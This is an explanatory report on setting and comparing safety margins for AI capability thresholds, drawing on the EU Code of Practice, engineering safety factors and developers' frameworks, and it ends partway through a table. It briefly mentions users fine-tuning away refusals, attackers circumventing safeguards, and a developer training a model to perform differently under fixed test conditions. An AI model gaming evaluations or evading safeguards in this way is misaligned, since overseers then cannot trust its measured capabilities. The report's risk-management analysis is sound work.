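# Safety margins for AI capability thresholds: how to set, report and compare them across developers

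## What a safety margin is and what the rules require

Companies that develop the most capable AI models publish safety frameworks, documents in which they promise stronger precautions once a model can do certain dangerous things, such as give a novice working help with a biological weapon or attack critical infrastructure through computer networks. A *capability threshold* is the level of a dangerous ability at which a developer says it must add safeguards or halt. A *safety margin* is the distance between that threshold and the level at which the developer acts. Developers need this margin because tests of AI models are sometimes wrong, and because a model can become more capable after testing, when users find better prompts or connect it to new tools.

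### Tests, safeguards and release

A *capability evaluation* is a test of what a model can do. It may be a set of exam questions, a series of practical tasks such as breaking into a mock computer network, or an experiment that compares people who have the model's help with people who do not. The score depends on both the model and *elicitation*, which is the testers' effort to bring out its abilities through prompts, tools, computing power and fine-tuning (extra training on a narrow kind of task). A model that fails a hacking task at the first attempt may succeed when it can run code and try a hundred times. Poor elicitation therefore makes a model look less dangerous than it is. The *elicitation gap* is the difference between what a test brought out and what a determined user could later bring out.

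A *safeguard* is a measure that keeps a capability from causing harm. Developers monitor how people use their models, restrict access to vetted users, protect the models' weights (the numerical parameters that anyone with a copy can run), and train the models to refuse certain requests. Which safeguards can work depends on the *release condition*, which is how the developer makes the model available: internal use only, vetted access, a public interface, or downloadable weights. A developer that serves a model through its own interface can monitor traffic, cut off a user or withdraw the model. Once others have downloaded the weights, the developer can do none of this, and users can fine-tune the model to remove its refusals. The same capability may therefore be acceptable under one release condition but not another.

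### One number line

The *alert level* is set below the capability threshold. A developer acts when a model's measured capability reaches the alert level, so that no model crosses the threshold unnoticed. One possible unit for both levels is the *time horizon*: the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. In an invented example, a developer sets its capability threshold (T) at 40 hours and its alert level (A) at 10 hours, and its current model (M) scores 4 hours.

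```
0   4     10                            40   time horizon (hours)
|---M-----A-----------------------------T----->
          |<----- required margin ----->|
    |<-------- achieved margin -------->|
```

The *required margin* is the distance from A to T, set by the developer's rule. It can be expressed as a difference, 40 − 10 = 30 hours, or as a ratio, 40 / 10 = 4, which is called a *safety factor*. The *achieved margin* is the distance from M to T for this particular model, which is 36 hours, or a factor of 10. The developer also fixes a *decision rule* in advance, which determines whether the model is acceptable given the measurement and its uncertainty. Under the simplest decision rule, which leaves out the uncertainty, the model is acceptable if M is no higher than A. This is equivalent to the achieved margin being at least as large as the required margin. If the next model scores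 16 hours, its achieved margin is 24 hours, or a factor of 2.5. That model is still far below the threshold, but it fails the rule, so the developer has to act.

A difference and a ratio describe the same margin here, but they set different alert levels if the threshold changes. With a threshold of 400 hours, a required margin of 30 hours puts the alert level at 370 hours, a factor of only 1.08 below the threshold, while a required factor of 4 puts it at 100 hours. If the ability doubles every four months, the developer has eight months between alert and threshold with the factor of 4, but only about two weeks with the 30-hour margin.

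The size of the margin needed depends on what it has to cover. An *allowance* is the part of a margin that covers one named source of error or change. Suppose the test understates the model's time horizon by a factor of 2, and better tools later raise it by a factor of 1.5. A model that scored exactly 10 hours then reaches 10 × 2 × 1.5 = 30 hours, below the threshold of 40. If later tools raise it by a factor of 2.5 instead, the model reaches 50 hours, which is above the threshold even though the model passed the rule. A model at the alert level stays at or below the threshold only if the product of these two factors is at most T/A.

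### Two kinds of threshold, and two margins

Developers use the word "threshold" for two different things. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a survey by an industry body whose members then included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, distinguishes them. An *enabling capability threshold* marks an ability that could make extreme harm possible if the developer released the model without further safeguards. This is the capability threshold on the number line. A model that crosses it may now need closer risk assessment and stronger protection, though it will not necessarily cause harm in the setting the developer has planned. An *acceptable training or deployment threshold* is the criterion for deciding whether a model that has crossed the capability threshold may be used or trained further with its safeguards in place.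 To apply it, a developer has to consider capability results, how effective the safeguards are expected to be and how resilient society is. In some frameworks, the decision also depends on the release condition.

The Frontier Model Forum does not discuss margins, but its distinction implies that a developer needs two. The first is set below the capability threshold, to give the developer time to prepare safeguards before the model requires them. The second is the gap between the protection that the developer has shown its safeguards provide and the least protection it would accept. For example, a developer might consider a safeguard adequate if a skilled attacker needs at least 100 hours to defeat it. With a safety factor of 2, the safeguard would have to last 200 hours in the developer's own tests. The extra time allows for outside attackers, who are more numerous than hired testers and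 keep trying for longer. Because more hours are safer, the level at which the developer acts is above the limit, whereas for capabilities it is below.

Neither margin can replace the other. Once a model has crossed the capability threshold, even a wide capability margin has been used up, and only the safeguards can prevent harm. A wide margin on safeguards doesn't help if the developer underestimated the model's capabilities and so never turned the safeguards on.

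The acceptable-deployment threshold also depends on the baseline against which a developer counts risk. The Frontier Model Forum describes two approaches. A developer can fix the baseline at a point in time, such as 2023, which is consistent but may put that developer at a disadvantage if others proceed with weaker safeguards. Or it can count only marginal risk, meaning what its model adds to what people can already do with existing tools and rival models. The Forum warns that this second approach permits "risk creep", in which many models each add a small, tolerable risk but the total becomes large. Under this approach, a developer's achieved margin can also widen without any change to its model or safeguards, because when a rival releases a dangerous model, the marginal risk of everyone else's models falls.

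### What the EU Code of Practice requires

The European Union's AI Act places special obligations on providers of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", roughly the most advanced models on the market. The Act leaves the practical detail to a code of practice. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes the Code as a voluntary tool, prepared by independent experts, that providers can use to demonstrate compliance. The Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025 and, with the AI Board, has confirmed that it is adequate for that purpose. The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not listed. Georgetown University's CSET, a policy research centre, called that chapter the clearest statement to date of how the EU expects developers to test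 and secure their models.

The Commission's English text is the only official one. In the wording of an unofficial copy, the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the safety margin appears in Measure 4.1, on deciding whether a risk is acceptable. For each systemic risk that it identifies, a signatory first defines "systemic risk tiers". These must be measurable, must refer to model capabilities (they may refer to other things as well), and must include at least one tier that the model has not reached. For risks outside a specified list, a signatory may use other criteria if tiers are unsuitable. It then explains how it will use the tiers to judge acceptability and why that use keeps the risk acceptable. When it applies them to a model, it must do so "incorporating a safety margin". The margin has to be "appropriate for the systemic risk" and has to take into account potential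 limitations, changes and uncertainties in:

- the sources of the risk, for example capability improvements after the time of assessment;
- the assessments, for example under-elicitation, or the historical accuracy of similar assessments;
- the effectiveness of safety and security mitigations, for example when someone circumvents, deactivates or subverts them.

The Measure refers to a single margin, but its list covers two, one for each kind of threshold. Capability improvements and under-elicitation belong to the margin on capabilities, because either can mean that a model is closer to the capability threshold than its evaluation showed. Failing mitigations belong to the margin on safeguards. The historical accuracy of assessments is relevant to both margins, since a developer can misjudge both its model and its safeguards.

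The margin has consequences under the next provision, Measure 4.2, which allows a signatory to proceed with developing, marketing or using a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or the signatory can reasonably foresee that they soon will be, it must restrict or withhold the model as necessary, add mitigations and reassess the risks before proceeding. The Code also asks for lighter tests at "trigger points" during a model's life, such as when training reaches a given amount of compute. Trigger points differ from alert levels, which are results that call for action.

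Before placing a model on the market, a signatory writes a Model Report for the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these providers. The AI Office has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Under Measure 7.2, the report must contain a detailed justification for why the risks are acceptable, "including details of the safety margins incorporated". It must also give the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, and explain how the signatory decided to proceed. If the AI Office considers a signatory to be acting in good faith, the signatory may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, but only if it supplies an interim report without delay. The interim report must include everything required under Measure 7.2.

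Neither Measure fixes a size, a unit or a method. The margin need only be "appropriate", and a signatory need only give "details" of it. One developer could report a margin of a factor of 4 in time horizon, with an allowance for each source of error. Another could write that its experts took a conservative view of the test results, and still argue that it had met the same requirements. Measure 3.4 makes the second approach easier by letting signatories express their risk estimates qualitatively, for instance as "moderate" or "critical". These labels are ordered, but the distances between them are undefined, so nobody can say how far below "critical" a "moderate" risk is.

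There is a reasonable case for the Code's open wording on the size of the margin, but the Code could still ask each signatory to name its unit and show how it arrived at its figure. The Frontier Model Forum points out that nuclear engineers can often base risk estimates on historical rates of component failure, while estimates for frontier AI are mostly qualitative, and the numerical ones often rest on expert consultation. A number written into the Code in 2025 would have had little evidence behind it, and a single number could hardly have suited both biological weapons and cyberattacks.

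The AI Office could still ask for that. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on the Code says that the Office may issue guidance to clarify the Code's concepts and will review the Code at least every two years. The Commission has already published similar work on other parts of the Code. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (28 October 2026) interprets Commitment 8, on who inside a company answers for systemic risk, and turns it into a detailed checklist. *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop about outside testers. A search found no equivalent document on the safety margin, though one may exist. The closest material found concerns the moving baseline. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* describes a meeting between the AI Office and signatories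 on 17 July 2026. They discussed clauses that let developers change their safety approach in response to competitors, and the Office said developers should use these only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. Outside the Commission, the evaluation organisation METR has written a sample framework with a separate heading for safety margins, but the framework has not had a legal review for compliance with the Code.

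### Why comparability matters

Three developers could share a capability threshold of 40 hours, with one acting at 10 hours, another at 35, and the third when its staff judge that a model is getting close. All three could truthfully say that they apply a safety margin, and a customer or regulator told only that could not tell them apart. The first developer would have to delay a release or build safeguards while the other two carried on, and it would get no credit for its caution. Outsiders could not catch the third breaking its commitment. Regulators already face a version of this problem. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, finds biological risk evaluations hard to compare across providers because methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See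 the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, argues that the AI Office is enforcing against definitions that are still partly the providers' own. Developers also need to compare margins, because several frameworks let a company reconsider its safeguards when a rival has weaker ones, usually on condition that it remains the more cautious of the two. A company cannot know whether it meets that condition unless it can compare its margin with its rival's.

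## How engineers set safety margins, and what carries over to AI

Other industries had to compare safety margins long before AI developers did, and they solved much of the problem by fixing part of the margin for everyone. Structural engineers share a definition of load and a reliability target, aircraft engineers share a safety factor, nuclear engineers share a level of statistical confidence, and toxicologists share a set of default allowances. *Generalizing the safety factor approach* (Clausen, Hansson and Nilsson, 2006) found no signs that engineers and toxicologists had ever communicated about their safety factors. Where the two groups still arrived at the same convention, it probably reflects the problem of setting margins rather than a property of steel or chemicals.

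### Structures: a shared reliability target

Builders have added spare strength since antiquity, but *Safety Factors*, an encyclopedia entry by Hansson, dates the earliest known explicit safety factors in engineering to the 1860s. In that decade, the German railway engineer A. Wöhler recommended a factor of 2 for tension (Hansson 2006, *Safe Design*). An engineer using a factor of 2 designs a bridge to withstand twice the greatest load it will carry in practice.

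A single factor does not show what it covers. One engineer may know the loads well but have unreliable steel, while another has good steel but uncertain loads. Both might use a factor of 2, and nobody could tell from that number whether either had allowed enough for the weak point. *Partial factors* give each source of uncertainty its own number. In the simplified rule that Clausen and Cantwell, in *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules*, set out, a structure passes if

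```
load × load factor  ≤  resistance / resistance factor
```

Both factors are at least 1. The load and the resistance are usually *characteristic values*, which are deliberately unfavourable. For example, engineers might use a load that only 5% of cases exceed and a strength that 95% of specimens reach.

BSI's *Eurocode* (2002), the British edition of the European standard EN 1990, recommends a factor of 1.35 on permanent loads, such as a building's own weight, and 1.50 on variable loads, such as people, furniture and wind. Take an office beam with invented loads of 100 kilonewtons (kN) of permanent weight, 60 kN from people and furniture, and 20 kN from wind. The wind counts at only 0.6 of its value, because it seldom peaks at the same moment as the floor load. The beam must then resist

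```
1.35 × 100  +  1.50 × 60  +  1.50 × 0.6 × 20  =  243 kN
```

compared with 180 kN before any factors. If the beam's characteristic strength is 300 kN and the factor for its material is 1.2, the engineer may count on 300 / 1.2 = 250 kN, and the beam passes.

Engineers can split the factors further. The factor on loads combines an allowance for uncertainty in the loads with one for errors in the model that calculates their effects. The allowance for model errors is usually between 1.05 and 1.15, and a reviewer who distrusts the model can raise it without changing the others.

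The standard also sets a common target for the result. Engineers subtract the effect of the loads from the resistance to get the spare strength, which varies because both quantities vary. The *reliability index*, written β, is the average spare strength divided by its standard deviation. If a beam has 76 kN to spare on average, with a standard deviation of 20 kN, β is 3.8. Because the index measures the margin relative to its uncertainty, an engineer who knows little about a beam has to leave more spare strength to reach the same β.

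When the spare strength follows a normal distribution, each β corresponds to a probability of failure. For homes and offices, the target β over 50 years is 3.8, or about 7 failures in 100,000. The target is 4.3 (roughly 1 in 100,000) for buildings such as concert halls, where a collapse could kill many people, and 3.3 (about 1 in 2,000) for farm buildings that people rarely enter.

An engineer can turn the target into a partial factor by dividing the design load by the characteristic load, which 5% of cases exceed. For a normally distributed main load, the design load is usually the mean plus 0.7 × β standard deviations. If the load averages 100 kN with a standard deviation of 15 kN, and β is 3.8, the design load is 100 + 0.7 × 3.8 × 15, or about 140 kN. The characteristic load is about 125 kN, so the partial factor is 140 / 125 = 1.12. With a standard deviation of 30 kN, the same target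 requires a factor of about 1.20.

The drafters took most of their numbers from long experience of building rather than deriving them this way. Engineers seldom use fully probabilistic methods to calibrate codes because they often lack the data. BSI's text calls the failure probabilities "notional", meaning they are used to calibrate codes and compare structures and need not match actual failure rates. The probabilities also leave out human error, which strongly affects how often structures fail. Evidently, an industry can find a shared target useful without taking the number literally.

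The standard deals with human error through supervision. It recommends that a separate organisation check designs in the class that includes concert halls, but allows designers of farm buildings to check their own work. Engineers may also increase the load factors by 10% for the highest class, though the standard says that measures such as these checks are normally preferable.

A shared format does not guarantee equal safety, because each country may choose its own values for many of the factors. In *Reliability of structural members designed with the Eurocodes NDPs*, Markova, Sousa and colleagues calculated the reliability of beams, slabs, columns and walls designed with the values chosen by 20 countries. The reliability index ranged from 2.9, for a composite floor slab in Latvia, to 6.8, for a masonry wall in the United Kingdom. These correspond to theoretical failure probabilities of about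 1 in 500 and less than 1 in 100 billion. The two extremes are different components, so the range overstates the effect of national choice alone, and the results for the most common uses matched the recommended levels. Some results fell short, and the researchers could identify which ones because the factors were numerical, so the same check is impossible for margins that AI developers describe only in words.

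### Aircraft: a shared factor and a reporting formula

Section 25.303 of the US Code of Federal Regulations (2010) sets the safety factor for large aircraft. Manufacturers must multiply the *limit load*, the greatest load they expect in service, by 1.5 unless another rule specifies otherwise. The result is the *ultimate load*. Both definitions come from the Code's rules for helicopters. Section 25.303 was still listed in the July 2026 contents of the Code's *Airworthiness Standards*.

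Regulators also set conditions for the test. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Factor of safety* (2008) required a small aircraft's structure to support its limit load without harmful permanent deformation, and its ultimate load for at least three seconds without failure. Manufacturers of large aircraft must check their load calculations against in-flight measurements unless they can show their methods are reliable.

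Aerospace engineers report the outcome for each part as a *margin of safety*:

```
margin of safety  =  allowable load / (limit load × safety factor)  −  1
```

If a part's allowable load, the most it can carry, is 165 kN and its limit load is 100 kN, the margin of safety is 165 / (100 × 1.5) − 1 = 0.10, so the part can carry 10% more than the rule requires. A margin of zero means the part just passes, and a negative margin means it fails. Spacecraft engineers use the same formula.

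This figure shows how far the achieved margin exceeds the required one. For an AI model, the capability threshold replaces the allowable load, and the measured capability replaces the limit load. In the earlier example, with a threshold of 40 hours and a required factor of 4, the model that scored 4 hours has a margin of safety of 40 / (4 × 4) − 1 = 1.5. A model at the alert level of 10 hours has a margin of 0, and the model that scored 16 hours has a margin of −0.375.

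The formula gives comparable margins only if companies use the same factor. Suppose a second developer has the same threshold and a model with the same score of 4 hours, but requires a factor of only 1.25. It would report a margin of 40 / (4 × 1.25) − 1 = 7, compared with 1.5 for the stricter developer, because a smaller factor produces a larger margin. Aircraft manufacturers can compare margins without stating the factor because the law sets it for all of them, but AI developers would have to report it with every result.

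Some parts need a safety factor above 1.5. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Special factors of safety* requires manufacturers to determine an extra factor for any part that has an uncertain critical design value, is likely to deteriorate before replacement, or varies because of how workers make or inspect it. If several factors apply, the manufacturer uses the highest.

### Nuclear plants: a shared level of confidence

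Nuclear engineers distinguish a *safety limit*, beyond which a barrier such as the metal casing around the fuel may fail, from an *acceptance criterion*, which the regulator sets at a safer value. Operators must show that even in a serious accident the plant would stay within the acceptance criterion. Suppose the casing may fail at 1,300 °C, the criterion is 1,200 °C, and the operator calculates a peak of 1,050 °C (all invented figures). The operator may use some of the 150 degrees between the calculated peak and the criterion, for instance to run the plant at higher power, but none of the 100 degrees between the criterion and the limit. On the number line, the safety limit corresponds to the capability threshold and the acceptance criterion to the alert level. An AI developer usually sets both itself, so it can use either part of the margin.

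Analysts used to calculate the peak by making a pessimistic assumption at every step, but nobody could say how cautious the final figure was. In *best-estimate analysis*, they instead use the most realistic model they have, vary the uncertain inputs over their plausible ranges in many simulated accidents, and examine the worst results. The usual standard, *95/95*, requires 95% confidence that at least 95% of possible outcomes meet the criterion.

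One percentage sets how much of the range of outcomes must be acceptable, and the other allows for the limited number of simulations. If an analyst runs ten simulations and all of them pass, the evidence is weak, because a plant that fails in 10% of cases would still pass all ten about 35% of the time (0.9^10). A sample-size formula, which comes up again under test error, gives the number of runs needed. The convention covers only what the simulation represents, so if the model omits a way for the casing to fail, more runs will not reveal it.

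Nuclear engineers also look for *cliff-edge effects*, in which a small change in conditions suddenly makes the outcome much worse. Floodwater just below the top of a protective wall may do no damage, but slightly higher water can disable every backup generator behind it. So engineers check how far conditions are from the nearest cliff edge, as well as how far the calculated result is from the criterion.

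AI capabilities can rise steeply in a similar way. Suppose an attack has ten steps, all of which must succeed, and a model completes each one 80% of the time, independently of the others. It completes the whole attack about 11% of the time. If a better tool raises its success rate on each step to 95%, its success rate on the whole attack rises to about 60%. A developer that measured only individual steps would record a modest improvement. To find out whether a model is near such a rise, testers can repeat an evaluation with slightly better tools or a slightly larger budget and see how much the result changes.

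### Toxicology: default allowances that data can replace

Toxicologists have to set limits for people from experiments on animals. In 1954 Arnold Lehman and Garth Fitzhugh of the US Food and Drug Administration proposed setting limits for food additives by taking the dose per kilogram of body weight that caused no harm in the animals and dividing it by 100. Hansson's entry reports that this figure is still in wide use. Toxicologists now often explain it as 10 × 10, with one factor for differences between animals and humans and another for differences among humans, though this explanation came after the number was proposed.

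They have since added allowances for other gaps in the evidence. Clausen and Cantwell list five factors, which an assessor multiplies together:

| What the factor covers | Usual size |
|---|---|
| Differences between animals and humans | 10 |
| People who are unusually sensitive | 10, sometimes as low as 1 |
| Short studies used to predict long-term effects | Below 10 |
| Studies that miss some possible harms | 1 to 100 |
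| Other concerns, by expert judgement | Below 10 |

If animals showed no harm at 50 mg per kilogram a day, the two standard factors give a human limit of 0.5 mg per kilogram a day. If the study was short and the assessor adds a factor of 3 to account for that, the limit falls to about 0.17 mg. A critic who thinks 3 is too small can dispute that factor without disputing the other two.

The defaults are meant for cases where evidence is missing. Once toxicologists have measured how a chemical behaves in animals and in humans, they can replace the corresponding default of 10 with a figure based on the data. Clausen and Cantwell quote the common view that less uncertainty permits a smaller factor, but they point out that new data might show humans are far more sensitive to a substance than rats, in which case the factor should rise above 10. A developer that studies its elicitation gap should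 likewise be prepared to find that its allowance was too small.

Engineers also revise their safety factors as they learn. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers has lowered the factor in its pressure-vessel code as materials, welding and inspection improved. BSI's text likewise permits a smaller factor on materials when builders inspect more strictly than the rules require, on the grounds that the better inspection makes up for the smaller factor.

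For some substances, including those that can cause cancer by damaging DNA, toxicologists may be unable to identify a safe dose. The European Food Safety Authority then uses a *margin of exposure*, which is the dose that produces a small, measurable effect in animals divided by the amount people consume. If the effect appears at 2 mg per kilogram of body weight and people consume 0.0005 mg per kilogram, the margin of exposure is 4,000. Assessors report this ratio and then judge how much concern it warrants. An AI developer could likewise report the ratio of threshold to measured capability along with its own judgment, so that readers who disagreed with the judgment could still use the ratio.

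A safety factor of 100 does not necessarily reduce risk 100-fold. As Hansson's entry explains, risk falls by the same factor as the dose only if harm is proportional to dose, and nobody knows how the two are related at very low doses. Similarly, AI developers do not know how the risk of an attack changes as a model's capability falls from the threshold to a quarter of it.

### What a factor covers that a calculation leaves out

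Hansson lists five sources of failure that safety factors are supposed to cover in structural engineering:

- loads higher than the designer foresaw;
- materials worse than the designer foresaw;
- an imperfect theory of how the structure fails;
- ways of failing that nobody knows about;
- human error, for instance in the design.

Engineers can often use probabilities to describe how loads and materials vary. The other three sources concern mistakes or gaps in the engineers' knowledge, and it is hard to see how a calculation could correct for the possibility that it is wrong.

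Even for loads and materials, probability estimates are least reliable for rare extremes, where engineers most need them. Two distributions may fit the measured strengths of a steel equally well but give very different probabilities of an extremely weak piece. Failures come from those rare pieces, and engineers seldom have enough data to choose between the distributions.

Hansson imagines a shipbuilder with a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship, and an analysis showing that lifeboats would cost more than $1 billion per life saved. He argues that a good engineer would install them anyway, because the analysis may be wrong. Even a small chance of error can greatly raise the risk. If the calculated chance of sinking is one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the calculation is wrong and the real figure is one in a thousand, the overall chance is about 11 in a million, nearly all of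 it from the possible error.

The *Titanic* is a similar example. Four of the sixteen compartments in its hull could flood without danger, and its owners took this as a reason to carry lifeboats for only about half the people on board.

Kush Varshney made an early proposal to bring such safety reserves into machine learning. He was concerned about the mismatch between the data used to train a model and the data it receives in use. He suggested choosing a model whose error, in the worst plausible case, stays within a set ratio of the best achievable error, or within a set difference from it. The ratio corresponds to a safety factor and the difference to an additive margin. However, his proposal protects the accuracy of a model's predictions, whereas a capability threshold concerns what a model can do when it works well.

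### Factors or probabilities

Some engineers would prefer to replace safety factors with probabilities. In principle, a probabilistic analysis can tell a designer how much safety an extra tonne of steel provides, which a factor of 2 cannot. Elishakoff (2004), in *Safety Factors and Reliability*, argues that safety factors are easier to understand in a probabilistic context. *Reliability based structural design* goes further and argues that a Bayesian approach, in which probabilities express degrees of belief, should in principle be able to handle every uncertainty. Defenders of this approach could point out that the ship calculation accounted for possible mistakes by including a 1% chance of one.

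The weak point of this reply is the 1%, because it could not be estimated from records of past ships. Doorn and Hansson conclude in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?* that the two approaches are complementary. Probabilistic analysis is particularly useful for setting priorities and evaluating the effect of a safety measure, while safety factors are needed where no meaningful probability is available. In practice, *Reliability based structural design* acknowledges, engineers still use other safety concepts alongside the Bayesian approach. The revised European standard still relies primarily on partial factors, according to UNI's *Scope of FprEN 1990*.

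Part of the dispute is resolved if a safety factor is only a method for making decisions. Clausen and Cantwell compare it to the rule that drivers should stay three seconds behind the car in front. The rule combines knowledge of reaction times and brakes with a judgement about how much delay is worth accepting for safety. A perfect calculation might give 2.8 seconds on one road and 3.3 on another, but a driver can apply the three-second rule at once. On this view, a developer can defend a factor of 4 without claiming it is ideal, provided the developer explains the evidence and judgement behind it.

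Thorburn and MacArthur object to the attention that engineers give to partial factors. They argue that adjusting the factors affects cost and everyday performance, while gross errors in design or construction are the greatest risk to the public. This seems to conflict with Hansson's list, which includes human error among the things that factors cover. The two views are compatible if factors cover small errors but not large ones. A factor of 1.5 will cover a load that the designer underestimated by 20%, but not a missing column. Similarly, no plausible allowance would protect a developer that tested the wrong version of its model, and independent checks would help more than a larger factor.

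The case for keeping safety factors is stronger for AI than for buildings. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) judge that estimates of AI risk are still highly unreliable, and they recommend that companies base their decisions mainly on capability thresholds. Probabilities can still help set the size of an individual allowance where there are data, as with the random variation in a test score.

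### Where the analogy fails

Engineers can learn from a long record of structures and failures. *Reliability background of the Eurocodes* (Vrouwenvelder, Dimova and colleagues) gives an overview of the probabilistic models that specialists use for loads, materials and errors of calculation. AI developers have nothing comparable, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds that rapid technical change has left the field without a stable scientific consensus. Most of the Eurocode's factors came from tradition rather than statistics, but that tradition rests on many buildings that stood for decades. AI developers have only a few years of experience, and each new model differs from the ones before it.

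An AI model's abilities can grow after it is tested, whereas the steel in a beam changes little in the days after a test. Aircraft rules allow for change after testing with a special factor for parts that deteriorate, but such wear is usually gradual and inspectors can look for it. A model's abilities may improve suddenly because of work by someone unknown to the developer.

A beam also has a physical breaking point, which engineers can find by loading specimens until they fail. Nothing comparable happens when a model's time horizon passes 40 hours, because people chose that threshold, and no test can show that they chose the right one. Koessler and colleagues found it unclear whether the thresholds that companies had set would keep risk at an acceptable level. The people who chose the threshold may also have set it low to be cautious, in which case a further margin counts the same caution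 twice. If they did not, the margin may be the only caution. Developers therefore need to state whether the threshold is their best estimate of where serious danger begins or a deliberately low figure. The closest parallel is toxicology, where people also choose the acceptable daily intake, but toxicologists can at least start from doses that harmed animals.

Standard engineering safety factors were not meant to cover deliberate misuse, which is the main concern behind AI thresholds for biological and cyber capabilities. Engineers have some experience of people who respond to a design. Hansson notes, for example, that drivers with better brakes have driven faster or braked later. But he also observes that bridge designers are not traditionally responsible for most of the harm that people do with or from their bridges, including crimes committed in dark corners. Unlike wind acting on a bridge,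 an attacker searches for the weakest safeguard, so a safeguard's performance against an average attack is little evidence of whether it is good enough. One clever method may also defeat several safeguards together, which engineers call common-cause failure.

AI developers also try to make each model more capable than the last, so successful work reduces the margin. Structural engineers have no comparable reason to bring a finished building closer to its breaking point. Rising capability mainly affects the capability margin, while adaptive attackers mainly affect the margin on safeguards. A capability margin therefore has to be large enough to last for a stated period, which a building code does not require in the same way.

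### The conventions AI developers can borrow

The numbers engineers use can't be assumed to suit AI. Aircraft designers apply a factor of 1.5 to the loads they expect on a well-understood structure. If an AI time horizon doubles every four months, a factor of 1.5 covers about ten weeks of growth. Toxicology's factor of 100 would put the alert level for a 40-hour threshold at 24 minutes. That factor combines ten for differences between species and ten for differences between people, neither of which applies to AI thresholds. The 95/95 standard is easier to transfer because it concerns sampling, but in an AI test it would cover only sampling error, not poor elicitation.

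The conventions around the numbers transfer better, because they do not depend on steel, failure records or fixed loads:

| Convention | Engineering example | Possible AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed definitions | Limit load means the greatest load expected in service | One definition of time horizon, with the same tasks and success rate for every developer |
| Fixed test conditions | The structure supports the ultimate load for three seconds | A stated number of attempts, set of tools and computing budget |
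| Named allowances | Separate factors for loads, materials and models | Separate factors for under-elicitation, later improvement and failing safeguards |
| A common target | A reliability index of 3.8 over 50 years | An agreed maximum chance of crossing the threshold unnoticed |

Developers would need to agree on definitions and test conditions, but this requires no new science. Fixed test conditions carry a risk for AI, because a developer could train its model to do well or badly under exactly those conditions, and attackers will not keep to them. Fixed conditions work best as a minimum that every developer reports, with further tests left to each developer's judgement. Named allowances need even less coordination, because a single company can publish them and outsiders can then replace any figure they doubt.

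A common target is harder, because developers cannot yet reliably calculate whether they have met one. The Eurocode's notional probabilities suggest that a common target may still be possible. If every developer used the same assumptions to estimate its chance of crossing the threshold unnoticed, the estimates could be used to rank their margins even if none was accurate. The ranking would still be wrong if the assumptions suited one developer's models better than another's.

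Competition is another reason to set a target that applies to every developer. Hansson notes that trees with large reserves of strength survive storms better but may lose the competition for light to taller trees with smaller reserves. A developer that keeps a wide margin when others don't faces the same disadvantage. In older industries, regulators have often set the target. Koessler and colleagues cite the UK nuclear industry, where a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. They suggest that AI companies start experimenting with risk limits and use them to help set capability thresholds, but they think regulators have the most legitimacy to decide how much risk the public should bear.

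## What developers' thresholds and margins say now

AI developers have adopted few of these conventions. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon all publish capability thresholds, but each describes danger in its own terms, and most leave the size of the margin to their staff's judgement. Anthropic once committed to a numerical margin but dropped it after finding that it could not measure the distance to the threshold.

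### The frameworks in force

In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and has amended it four times since. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, lists for each threshold the measures the company plans to take whatever its rivals do and, separately, those it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". A model that crosses a threshold therefore triggers the company's own plans, but whether Anthropic follows the more demanding recommendations depends largely on what competitors do.

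OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, with two thresholds for each. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it deploys a model that reaches "High", and also during development if the model reaches "Critical". In May, OpenAI (2026) added a separate Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices fit Californian and European law, but kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. Constantin (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework after the Hugging Face breach. A search found no replacement published by early December 2026, so the April 2025 version still appears to be in force.

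Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework sets thresholds called critical capability levels, which are the minimum capabilities a model would need to cause severe harm by some foreseeable route if nobody added safeguards. For Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, the best guide is METR's December 2025 survey, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Any of these companies may have revised its wording since.

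### Cyber thresholds side by side

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), which proposes common minimum thresholds, collects the exact wording of the cyber thresholds at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. For the other four companies, the table gives the general rule METR quotes for each, which covers cyberattacks among other risks. A dash means the quoted wording contains nothing under that heading.

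| Developer | Cyber threshold | Stated as | Baseline | Lower level | Rule on test timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | None | – | – | – | Recurring Risk Reports |
| Google DeepMind | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Outcome | A world without generative AI | Alert threshold in early-warning tests | Yes |
| OpenAI, High | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or by finding and exploiting useful flaws | Capability | – | – | Yes |
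| OpenAI, Critical | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plans and carries out novel attacks from a general goal | Capability | – | High | Yes |
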